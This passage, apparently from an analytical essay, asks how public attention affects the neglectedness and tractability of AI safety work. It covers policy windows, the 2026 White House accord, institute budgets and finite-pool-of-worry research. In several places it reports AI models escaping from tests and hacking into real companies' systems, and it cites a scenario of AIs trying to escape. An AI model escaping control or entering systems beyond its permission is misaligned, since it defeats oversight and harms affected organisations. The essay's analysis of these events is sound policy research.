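This resembles the pattern Jones and Baumgartner describe, in which a subject stays with specialists for years and then suddenly reaches the main agenda. Members of Congress used their staff and days differently in those two months without gaining more of either, which is why the share of time was the weakest assumption in the estimate. If catastrophic risk rose to a quarter of the work on AI bills, it would take up about 11 full-time posts instead of one to four, and more if AI's share of all staff time also rose.

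Floor time did not increase in the same way. The election was two months away, and people involved in the talks thought the senators' bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before then. LaCasse said the chance of any such law passing by then was possibly remote. Some House Democrats were looking ahead to a select committee on AI with subpoena power if their party won the House. A new committee would provide hearing slots reserved for AI, but its bills would still have to wait for floor time. LaCasse expected resistance from Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI, who would have to share the subject with the new committee.

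## Does attention make money and work go further?

Suppose a think tank had finished a good bill on testing advanced AI models in the spring of 2026, when few congressional offices would have had time to read it. By September, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill, and the same text might have found a sponsor within days at no extra cost. Attention would then act as a multiplier, changing how much each dollar or year of work achieves.

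### A small model

Let progress on a problem be

progress = A × k × ln(R)

R is the money and work already going to the problem, measured in dollars. A is how receptive the political setting is, and k is a constant. This is the logarithmic model of diminishing returns, with its constant split into k and A so that A can change.

An extra dollar then brings A·k/R of progress. In the method's terms, 1/R is neglectedness and A·k is tractability, so a change in A affects tractability but not neglectedness. Rockwell (2023) raised that question about AI safety ("AIS") with EA Forum readers in *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* Eli Rose, who worked for a large funder, replied that neglectedness should keep meaning the resources invested, and that the chance of success fits better under tractability.

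A surge of attention can enter the model in several ways.

| Effect of the surge | Value of an extra dollar | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | A·k/R | the same |
| It doubles A | 2A·k/R | double |
| It adds an amount equal to R | A·k/2R | half |
| Both | 2A·k/2R | the same |

Two assessors who watch the same surge in attention can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of four. That is 1.2 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, which is too small a gap to rank one problem above another with confidence but enough to change the order of problems with close scores. More generally, if attention multiplies A by m and total resources by s, the value of an extra dollar is multiplied by m/s.

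When the two effects cancel, an extra dollar is worth the same as before, so a donor has no new reason to give or hold back. But the attention has still more than doubled total progress on the problem, from A·k·ln(R) to 2A·k·ln(2R).

The model is crude, partly because it applies the new value of A to all past work on the problem. Some of that work does gain value later, such as a report that officials finally read, but much of it, such as a failed meeting in 2024, does not.

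It also gives A the same value for every kind of work, although a receptive Congress does little for a researcher studying the insides of neural networks. About 500 of the field's 1,100 people did policy and other non-technical work in 2025. If everyone's work was equally valuable before, and attention doubles the value of only the non-technical work, the average rises by 45% instead of 100%. A donor who can choose between technical and policy work would move money towards policy.

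### How large the multiplier would have to be

Resources (R) have grown so much since 2022 that an extra dollar now achieves less than it did then, unless governments' receptiveness (A) has also grown at least sixfold. Participants in Rockwell's discussion put 2022 spending on AI safety at $200 million to $300 million, including perhaps $50 million by AI companies. Grantmakers alone expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. That is six to nine times as much, and R has probably grown by more, because the 2026 figure excludes spending by AI companies.

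Hardly anyone measures receptiveness. The closest measure is the share of briefed British lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement, which rose by half, from about one in three to about one in two. Some of that increase must come from practice and from early signers introducing their colleagues. But a rate that starts at one in three can at most triple, so this measure would miss a larger change. Nor can a multiple describe the improvement for a law that had no chance in 2022 and has a small chance now, because its chance started at zero.

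### Policy windows

Political scientists have offered two main reasons why attention might raise A. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in Washington in the late 1970s. Kingdon describes three largely independent streams: problems that people want the government to deal with, proposals that specialists keep refining, and politics (elections, changes of administration and shifts in the national mood).

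A policy window opens when a crisis or a political change lets somebody join the three. It usually closes soon, because people feel they have dealt with the problem or because the next crisis arrives. There is rarely time to write a proposal from scratch, so people who have one ready have an advantage. Supporters of urban mass transit, for example, offered much the same proposal first as a remedy for traffic jams, then for air pollution, and then for the energy shortage.

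If Kingdon is right, attention raises A mostly for work already done. A donor who starts funding when a policy window opens may be too late. The House task force's report on AI took 16 months to become a bill, longer than most bursts of public interest last.

As a made-up example, suppose A is 1 in quiet times and 10 in a window, and there is a one-in-five chance of a window next year. Preparing a proposal now then has an expected A of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Preparation would be nearly three times as valuable as if windows never opened, even if nobody in government is interested this year.

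Whittlestone gives similar advice to people who work on AI safety policy when governments aren't interested. They can try to raise interest by making better arguments, which in the model means spending money to increase A. They can also accept the current level of interest and look for proposals that serve other aims too, such as using AI to develop vaccines, or helping governments prepare for AI-assisted attacks on power and water systems. Whittlestone warns against doing this under false pretences. Finally, they can write blueprints for rules that have no chance today, to have them ready when interest returns.

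Kingdon's interviews cover only two subjects in one country's federal government over a few years, and people who explain why a law passed tend to make the story neater than it was. Policy windows are also easiest to recognise after a policy has passed. If analysts say a window was open whenever a policy passed and closed whenever one failed, no event could count against the theory. A fair test would include cases where attention surged and a good proposal was ready, but nothing passed.

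### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper, in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), argues that business gets its way more easily on issues the public ignores. Culpepper compared the politics of hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed the subject, and company managers generally got the rules they wanted, though what they wanted differed between countries. Managers knew more than the politicians and sat on the informal groups that drafted the rules, and journalists relied on them to explain what was at stake.

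Executive pay was different because voters were angry about it. When voters care, a politician gains by learning the subject and taking a side, and technical expertise no longer decides the outcome. By this argument, a surge of attention raises A for anyone who wants rules that companies oppose, whether or not they have a proposal ready.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of attention, because subjects don't become quiet at random. Companies may work hardest to keep the public away from the subjects they care about most, and takeover law is dull enough that most people would ignore it anyway. A loud debate also doesn't guarantee a strong rule. Executive pay kept rising in many countries after politicians had promised to restrain it.

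AI policy offers some support for Culpepper's argument. Much of the industry wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously after it drew heavy publicity. Publicity doesn't fully explain the result, because state politicians of both parties had their own reason to resist losing power to Washington. Industry's share of witnesses at congressional AI hearings also nearly tripled over the same years in which AI became a prominent public issue, which counts against Culpepper's argument, though companies can testify more often and still lose.

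### The argument in 2023

When Rockwell asked in June 2023 what it would take for AI safety to stop being neglected, some well-informed people thought that had nearly happened. Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, replied the same day that AI safety had always had far more media coverage than people doing something about it, and that this might continue. Shulman suggested watching whether coverage led to more than a few hundred people working on the problem itself, and whether governments would put safety first when it conflicted with other goals, such as winning a race to build advanced AI.

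Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made the optimistic case some months later, after President Biden's executive order on AI and the British summit. Barnett objected to the assumption in many stories about AI catastrophe that society would fail to notice the danger or do little about it. Barnett argued that governments usually regulate frightening new technologies, and that AI would improve visibly over years, giving people time to learn. Barnett added that the order, the summit, the hearings and the open letters had all come before AI had done much harm. Their timing suggested that impressive language models had prompted them, rather than a push by effective altruists.

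Barnett thought people should keep working on AI risk, but since substantial regulation was likely anyway, they should try to make it thoughtful and well aimed instead of campaigning for it to exist. Barnett's cautionary example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with support from both parties. The law banned people from getting around digital locks on copyrighted works, and critics say this discouraged research on cryptography.

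Barnett thought attention had opposite effects on two kinds of work. Once many people are demanding regulation, one more person demanding it adds little, so for that work attention increases R in the model. For designing good rules, attention increases A, because somebody in power is now ready to use them. A donor who applies a single figure to all "AI policy" work would miss this difference.

Shulman's position fits neither treatment. If journalists and politicians talk about AI but don't do the kind of work that reduces catastrophic risk, A and R do not change for that work, and neither does the value of the next dollar.

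### What Covid-19 did for pandemic preparedness

Shulman's evidence was Covid-19, which closed schools and borders and drew at least as much attention as any hearing or headline could. Yet the biological risks that could be worst for humanity remained neglected, and engineered pandemics in particular stayed "off the radar". The Biden administration asked Congress for a pandemic prevention plan much like the one effective altruists had suggested. Congress turned it down, Shulman wrote, because it still saw the subject as a low priority.

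Kingdon's theory needs to explain cases like this one, in which the problem was obvious, the proposal was ready and the president supported it. The likeliest explanation within the theory is that the window had closed by the time the proposal arrived, with politicians and voters tired of the subject. That may well be true, but one could give the same explanation after any proposal failed.

Vasco Grilo, another participant, objected that Shulman was measuring too narrowly. Even if Covid-19 hadn't led more people to work on pandemics that could threaten humanity's survival, it might have led more to work on pandemics in general, and some of that work would help against the worst ones. Governments might also spend more when the next pandemic begins. Grilo didn't know how large these effects were. Shulman answered that, in both biology and AI, only people focused on the worst cases attempt certain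 whole categories of work, and that this work has its own curve of diminishing returns.

If that's right, R should be two numbers, one for general work and one for focused work. A vaccine factory built because of Covid-19 adds to the first but barely affects what the next dollar achieves on, say, screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The disagreement is then about how much general work helps focused work, which nobody in the discussion tried to measure.

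Whether a field is neglected also depends on what it is compared with. Another participant, Linch, cited an estimate that the world's quality-adjusted spending on reducing the worst biological risks was about $1 billion a year, three times the figure for AI safety. Because the estimate is a single figure, it can't show what Covid-19 changed.

Covid-19 is an imperfect guide to AI because it was one event that most people eventually regarded as over, whereas AI systems keep improving and each new one can renew the attention. Still, the public drew its lessons from the disease it had lived through, not from a worse one that somebody might design. People who read about AI systems breaking into company networks might likewise learn about the risk of hacking without learning anything about the risk of extinction.

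### Institutes and an executive order

The year 2023 is the clearest case of attention leading to action, because there was no disaster to explain why governments acted. Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in November, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT moved governments largely because ministers, journalists and voters were all suddenly talking about it, so it isn't really a rival explanation to attention.

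Biden's executive order of October 2023, which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked it in the first week of his second term, in January 2025. Stanford HAI's timeline for that month lists an order that rescinded earlier AI directives and aimed to remove regulatory barriers and strengthen American dominance. The change of government explains this better than any drop in attention, since 43% of Americans still reported concern about extinction from AI five months later. An executive order depends on the president's attention, which public concern doesn't directly determine.

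The American institute survived, so it was available when interest returned. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more emphasis on national security and foreign AI, according to the think tank IFP. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that by 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI examine their most advanced models before release. In late June a House committee approved a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the centre.

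This supports Kingdon's point about preparation better than any bill does. Officials used the window of 2023 to create an office, and three years later companies could send their models to it. It is weaker evidence that public attention helps, because the agreements came within weeks of Mythos, and officials who learn that a model can attack banks and power grids don't need press coverage to take it seriously.

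IFP's account of those weeks suggests that officials reacted to the model itself. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called an impromptu meeting with bank chiefs. The agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. By then, IFP says, people had been warning for more than a year that such capabilities were close, but the government was still "largely unprepared". Coverage and warnings in 2025 had evidently not raised A enough to get the government prepared.

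### Budgets

Budgets are a better test than announcements because they show what a government is willing to give up. Plans from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT, 2025) allotted the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". With any inflation, that is a gradual cut in real terms. Two years after the summit, attention had been enough to sustain the institute but not to expand it.

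A year later the government changed course. In October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the institute was to get an additional £120 million, half the total the earlier plan gave it for the four years from 2026/27. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million was for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

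In between, Anthropic had announced Mythos, AI models had escaped from tests and entered real companies' systems, ControlAI had recruited more than 125 parliamentarians, and Britain had a new chancellor, John Healey. Any of these could have led to the money, and one country's budget isn't enough to show which did. The biosecurity money also bears on Shulman's example, because it came more than six years after Covid-19 began, as part of a package on AI.

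The United States spends much less. IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million a year, including a loan, and estimates the centre would need $26 million for a minimal version of its tasks and $84 million to do all of them. The United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain as a share of total government spending.

The Trump administration asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million (IFP gives $27 million) in the 2027 financial year, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*. The centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would lose 28% of its budget, not counting projects that individual members of Congress had added, so the increase is a sign that the administration gives CAISI priority.

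But the request can't be a response to the events of 2026, because officials prepared it before Mythos came out. Its stated purpose also has little to do with catastrophe. Gates and Szakal first list faster innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", and then testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The most likely cause is competition with China. Congress was also still negotiating the 2027 budgets after the midterms, with temporary funding due to run out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

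Money that attention brings in this way belongs in R like any other money. At about $1.30 to the pound, the British and American institutes together cost roughly $100 million a year before the latest increase, or about a twentieth of what grantmakers expect to give in 2026, so their funding hardly makes AI risk less neglected. If they matter, it is because a government office can do things a charity can't, such as see a model before its release or use classified information about biological weapons.

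### Laws on frontier models

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, doesn't fit the idea that more attention simply leads to more safety law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after the federal government had turned away from AI safety. It requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed one of the country's most publicised AI proposals, SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm.

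Between the two bills, a group of experts wrote a report at Newsom's request. Stanford HAI notes that the report, published in June 2025, proposed transparency, safety and whistleblower rules. The law that followed in September addresses many of the same subjects. Kingdon's theory explains this fairly well, since legislators had a finished proposal that the governor had asked for. Culpepper's theory explains it less well, because the more publicized bill was vetoed. But the second bill was also weaker, so companies had less reason to resist it. Perhaps the publicity over the first bill made some law on the subject hard to avoid, and the quiet work afterwards determined what that law would contain.

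States enacted only one other law on frontier models in 2025, New York's, so attention to AI seems to have produced rules on deepfakes far more readily than rules on catastrophic risks. People who are receptive to concerns about one danger of AI don't automatically become receptive to concerns about another.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

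- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the others' reports

Under the accord, companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that wording with the testing incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) likewise presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. So the incidents are the best explanation for what the accord contains.

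Public attention may help explain why a president who had resisted calls for new rules held a public signing. In the spring, when officials were worried about Mythos, they had arranged access to models through a small office in the Commerce Department. By September, voters were paying attention, and the administration had a reason to be seen acting. The midterms were five weeks away, and 71% of Americans preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. This is an inference from the timing, and vanity or the companies' wish to avoid legislation would also explain the ceremony.

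An incident can influence officials through attention, for example if a break-in makes the news and the coverage moves a president to act. The incident is an alternative explanation to attention only if officials would have done the same after a private briefing. That seems likely for the agreements in May but not for the September ceremony.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) lists what they agreed to.

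| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

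The dates came a month after the election, so the accord wasn't only an election promise. But by then there was another recent cause for alarm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the statement on the meeting also covered AI companies' recent discoveries about weaknesses in cryptography, which the government said posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

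All the commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on AI, treated it as proof that they were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", Basu reports. Culpepper's argument suggests that business would lose ground on a subject that gets this much attention. It did lose some, since the companies took on new duties, but they kept the right to choose their auditors and write their own standards.

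### How the predictions have held up

Shulman's first test now has a fairly clear answer. The AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, well above a few hundred, so the coverage had some effect. Part of the growth comes from grants by people who had worried about AI since long before ChatGPT, so it is hard to say how many of the new staff joined because of the coverage. News coverage rose sixfold within months, while staff took three years to nearly triple, so the imbalance Shulman described probably widened.

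The record supports Shulman on the second test. The government cited American dominance both when it revoked the 2023 order and when it asked for more money for CAISI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 as serving innovation, cybersecurity and American leadership. The September accord calls for companies to add controls while they continue developing AI. None of these measures puts safety first where that would slow development.

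Barnett correctly predicted that society would respond and how it would do so. Barnett had quoted a scenario by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn as an example of assuming that the public would be inattentive. In the scenario, AI systems try to escape or hack into computers, and the news is "as quickly forgotten as an oil spill". Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, but people did not forget it in a few days. Senators opened negotiations within two months, and companies were still agreeing on deadlines in December.

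Barnett also expected the rules to be good, but there is less evidence for that. Barnett's most precise prediction was a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would, before 2035, adopt safety regulations with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. One such requirement would be to test a model in a simulation to see whether it behaves differently when there is no sign of monitoring. The deadline is still eight years away. SB 53 requires disclosure, which falls short of such a requirement, and the accord calls for monitoring of "alignment" without specifying how to measure it.

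Barnett's practical advice now looks sounder than the optimism behind it. Six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, but the accord doesn't specify what an auditor must examine, what access to the models it gets, or what happens if it finds a problem. A campaign for audits in general would now add little, but someone who can write a usable standard for these audits before the companies set their own at the end of January might achieve a lot with a few weeks' work.

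## Does attention to one danger take attention from another?

The officials, senators and reporters who spent part of the autumn of 2026 on AI safety could have spent that time on something else, even where no donor paid for it. Some critics of the focus on catastrophic AI risk say that it draws attention away from other causes, such as climate change and pandemics. Others say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and sexual deepfakes.

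Attention doesn't have to be wholly zero-sum for these critics to have a point. Let d, the displacement rate, be the attention that other subjects lose for each unit that AI risk gains. At d = 1 attention is fully zero-sum, and at d = 0 the subjects don't compete. A negative d means that attention to one danger brings attention to others as well. If a unit of attention is worth v₁ when it goes to AI risk and v₂ when it goes to the subjects that lose out, then

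net gain from one more unit of attention to AI risk = v₁ − d × v₂

If d is 0.2, extra attention to AI risk does net good when it is worth more than a fifth as much as the attention it replaces. A critic who considers extinction by AI a fantasy gives attention to AI risk no value (v₁ = 0), so any displacement is a loss. Someone who thinks AI could well kill everyone may accept even complete displacement (d = 1). Two people can therefore agree on d and still disagree about whether the displacement matters.

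### The finite pool of worry

The main theory behind a positive displacement rate is the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people have a limited capacity to worry, so when they worry more about one risk they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the theory. *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (Weber, 2010) describes an experiment that tested it.

Farmers in Argentina decided what to plant and how to grow it in two scenarios, the second of which added a forecast of bad weather for the season. In each scenario, they rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were about the weather and climate, politics, the cost of supplies, and crop prices. In the second scenario, worry about climate rose and worry about politics fell, although the political risk was identical. The theory predicts this, but the farmers may have rated politics lower only by comparison with the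 bad forecast, while worrying about it as much as before.

Weber also cites Pew polls in which the share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009. The financial crisis came in between, and Weber suggests that economic worries replaced environmental ones. But American opinion on climate was also splitting along party lines in those years, which could have lowered the figure even without the financial crisis.

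Weber points out that people can save or borrow money, but have only a small, fixed amount of attention for new information. Attention might therefore be finite even if worry isn't, so the two need separate tests.

### Worry about the climate during Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test both, because if a new danger can push an older one out of people's minds, the pandemic should have done so.

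Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Surveying the same people twice means that a change in the answers can't come from a change in who answered, as it could with two different samples. The average answer barely changed on three of the four questions about how serious climate change is. The fourth question, about the threat to "you and your family", showed a fall of 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and that people cause it rose very slightly.

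The respondents also said which danger they thought was the bigger threat to the future.

| Bigger threat to | Covid-19 | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| The United Kingdom | 43% | 42% |
| Europe | 40% | 45% |
| The world | 33% | 55% |

Other events in those 14 months, including school climate strikes and the Australian wildfires, may have raised concern by about as much as the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because only about 3% of respondents said that they or a relative had joined the strikes, and having heard of such events did not predict a change in respondents' answers. A bigger limitation is that Weber's theory is about feeling worried, and a person can call a problem serious without feeling worried about it.

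The same researchers counted words in almost 124 million tweets from the UK. Tweets containing "climate" made up 0.145% of the total in the year before the pandemic and 0.064% from March to August 2020, a fall of more than half. Tweets containing "covid" made up 1.511% in those six months.

Shares of a total always add up to 100%, so at least one other subject had to lose share when Covid arrived. Tweets about climate fell by 56%, but they would have fallen by only about 1.5% if every subject had lost in proportion. Even if the pandemic's true share of tweets was ten times as high, because people used words the count missed, such as "lockdown" or "virus", the proportional loss would have been only 15%. People who tweet about climate must have been unusually likely to switch to the pandemic, or else lockdown removed the marches and meetings they used to tweet about.

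Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, studied the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), describes a dataset of about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As Covid cases rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them rose a little. People who became more worried about Covid also tended to become more worried about climate change. Weber's own project thus found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry, but it did find signs of a finite pool of attention.

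The poster also reports that news and Twitter attention to unemployment and the economy rose with attention to Covid. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so stories often covered both. Attention to AI extinction risk and attention to deepfakes might compete, as they did for Covid and climate, or rise together, as they did for Covid and unemployment.

### What people stop saying

Two political scientists at Stony Brook University, Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, read the Twitter data differently. They collected nearly 19 million tweets that mention climate change. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), the number fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, even though 2021 had more Twitter users and more hurricanes and wildfires. When COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, tweets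 about climate also contained less fear and anger. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as support for the finite pool of worry.

Smirnov estimated that every thousand new American COVID deaths went with 3,308 fewer climate tweets a day (Dunaief, *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says*). That is roughly 15% of the daily total in 2019, which was about 22,000.

A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), used three word lists to detect emotion in nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It again found less fear and anxiety in the tweets during Covid surges. The link was strongest in 2020 and weaker in each of the next two years.

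The survey and tweet findings can both be accurate. A person who stopped tweeting about climate in April 2020 may have been just as worried but had nothing new to say. Those who kept tweeting may have been scientists and officials, who write more calmly, so the average tweet could become less fearful without anyone's feelings changing. Only the surveys followed individuals, so they are better evidence about worry, while the tweets are better evidence about attention. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of young people's climate anxiety, also calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed, though it cites research in which worry about climate fell during wars.

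Lost attention can also come back when a new event renews interest in the subject, even if the crisis that displaced it continues. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate stories fell by 80% as Covid spread in the spring. It recovered partially and briefly in the autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, while the pandemic continued.

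### When lost coverage costs money

The best evidence that a drop in attention, such as a fall in tweets, has practical consequences comes from disaster relief. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government sent no relief. A year earlier, a storm of similar size had struck India when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

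In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether this was a coincidence. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About 10% appeared on the main American evening news programmes, and about 20% received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance.

Worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would be misleading. Eisensee and Strömberg looked for reasons a disaster might miss the news that were unrelated to its severity. One was the Olympic Games, and the other was "news pressure", the number of minutes that the top three stories took up on a typical broadcast in the 40 days after the disaster. When those stories run long, less time remains for other news.

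| Competing news | Chance of coverage | Chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three stories | down 4 points | down 3 points |
| The disaster happens during the Olympics | down 5 points | down 6 points |

Since only a tenth of disasters got any coverage, a drop of four or five percentage points is large. Coverage made little difference to relief for very big disasters, which would have received it anyway, or for very small ones, which would not have received it even with coverage. Across all disasters, being on the news probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 points. For borderline cases, which make the news only on a quiet day, the estimated increase is about 68 points, but this is imprecise, with a standard error of 25.

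One objection is that big news might reduce aid by distracting officials directly, rather than by keeping disasters off television. Eisensee and Strömberg tested this by excluding the third of cases in each year with the highest news pressure and, separately, the four summer Olympics that had caused political disputes. The pattern remained. It also seems unlikely that an ambassador would declare more disasters when there is little other news, unless the ambassador is responding to what the news covers.

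When a school shooting in Atlanta pushes a storm in India off the news, the shooting gains airtime, but its victims don't receive the relief money that India loses. Competition for news time can therefore be zero-sum and still reduce the total amount of relief money.

News coverage also favours some victims over others. By the paper's estimate, a drought has to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar imbalance in 135 million news articles published since 2016, with much more attention to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than to floods and droughts. So a new subject may displace attention that was not going to the most important problem.

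### Could AI risk crowd out other causes?

In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and colleagues make the wider of the two charges, that treating extinction by AI as a global priority will probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. Unlike most critics, they explain how this would happen. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing.

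One danger could plausibly displace another in people's minds, and the Covid studies suggest that this applies to attention more than to worry. But Covid dominated the news, whereas AI catastrophe gets little coverage. In the six months after ChatGPT's launch, a large news site published about 47 articles a month that mentioned AI, probably fewer than four of them about catastrophe. Even if all the catastrophe articles had replaced articles on climate or pandemics, readers would hardly have noticed. The number is probably higher since the incidents of 2026, but it would have to rise enormously to match coverage of the pandemic.

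Displacement is easier to see inside organisations whose work is comparing causes. In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to put its new effort into helping people work on the transition to AI that matches human abilities, while keeping its existing material on other problems online. A staff member who spends an hour writing about AI can't spend that hour writing about factory farming, so d is close to 1 for the organisation's staff time. Its leaders chose this deliberately because they thought v₁ was much larger than v₂.

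In at least one case, attention to AI risk seems to have helped fund pandemic preparedness. The British package of October 2026 that raised the AI Security Institute's budget also contained money for biosecurity. Officials who fear that AI could help somebody design a pathogen have a reason to pay for laboratories that would detect one. Climate change has no such connection with AI catastrophe, so AI risk is more likely to compete with climate than with pandemics, though nobody seems to have measured either effect.

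### The charge that extinction talk distracts

The narrower charge has been far more popular, and it predates ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews published in August 2022, some experts suspected that vivid stories about superintelligence distracted the public from more pressing problems.

After the open letters about AI risk in 2023, critics repeatedly argued that attention to extinction risk takes attention from AI's other dangers. Mollman (2023), in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*, quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, calling such debates an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, wrote in New Scientist that the claims about AI risk were scary because they were "significantly reshaping and redirecting conversations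 about the impacts of AI". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

Gomez's claim is about public debate, Aitken's is about what the debate covers, and Buolamwini's is about money and lawmakers' time. Buolamwini's claim would matter most if true, and it is also the easiest to check, because grants and bills leave records.

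The critics have different interests too. Gomez's company, Cohere, sells AI and gains if the public stops associating its product with extinction. Many others think AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. In their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threats, and describe extinction warnings as hype that surrounds many AI firms.

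A House of Lords committee did not rule out catastrophe, but it concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

### The argument premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the charge as a formal argument. They are not neutral, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Still, their reconstruction makes clear that a critic has to show first that talk of extinction has four effects, and second that these effects distract people from present harms.

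| Alleged effect of extinction talk | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype about AI and more investment | ChatGPT explains the investment better |
| Technology executives dominate the policy debate | They were already powerful, and many academics and others signed the same warnings |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies react to present embarrassments, as when Google suspended a Gemini image tool that produced historically inaccurate pictures |
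| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Governor Newsom signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed California's bill on catastrophic harm |

Against the second premise, they reply that attention isn't always zero-sum. More investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future risks, and rules for today's systems may also reduce the risk from later ones. They concede some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudiced material from the training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this achieves nothing. If a developer has time for only one safety measure, their priorities compete.

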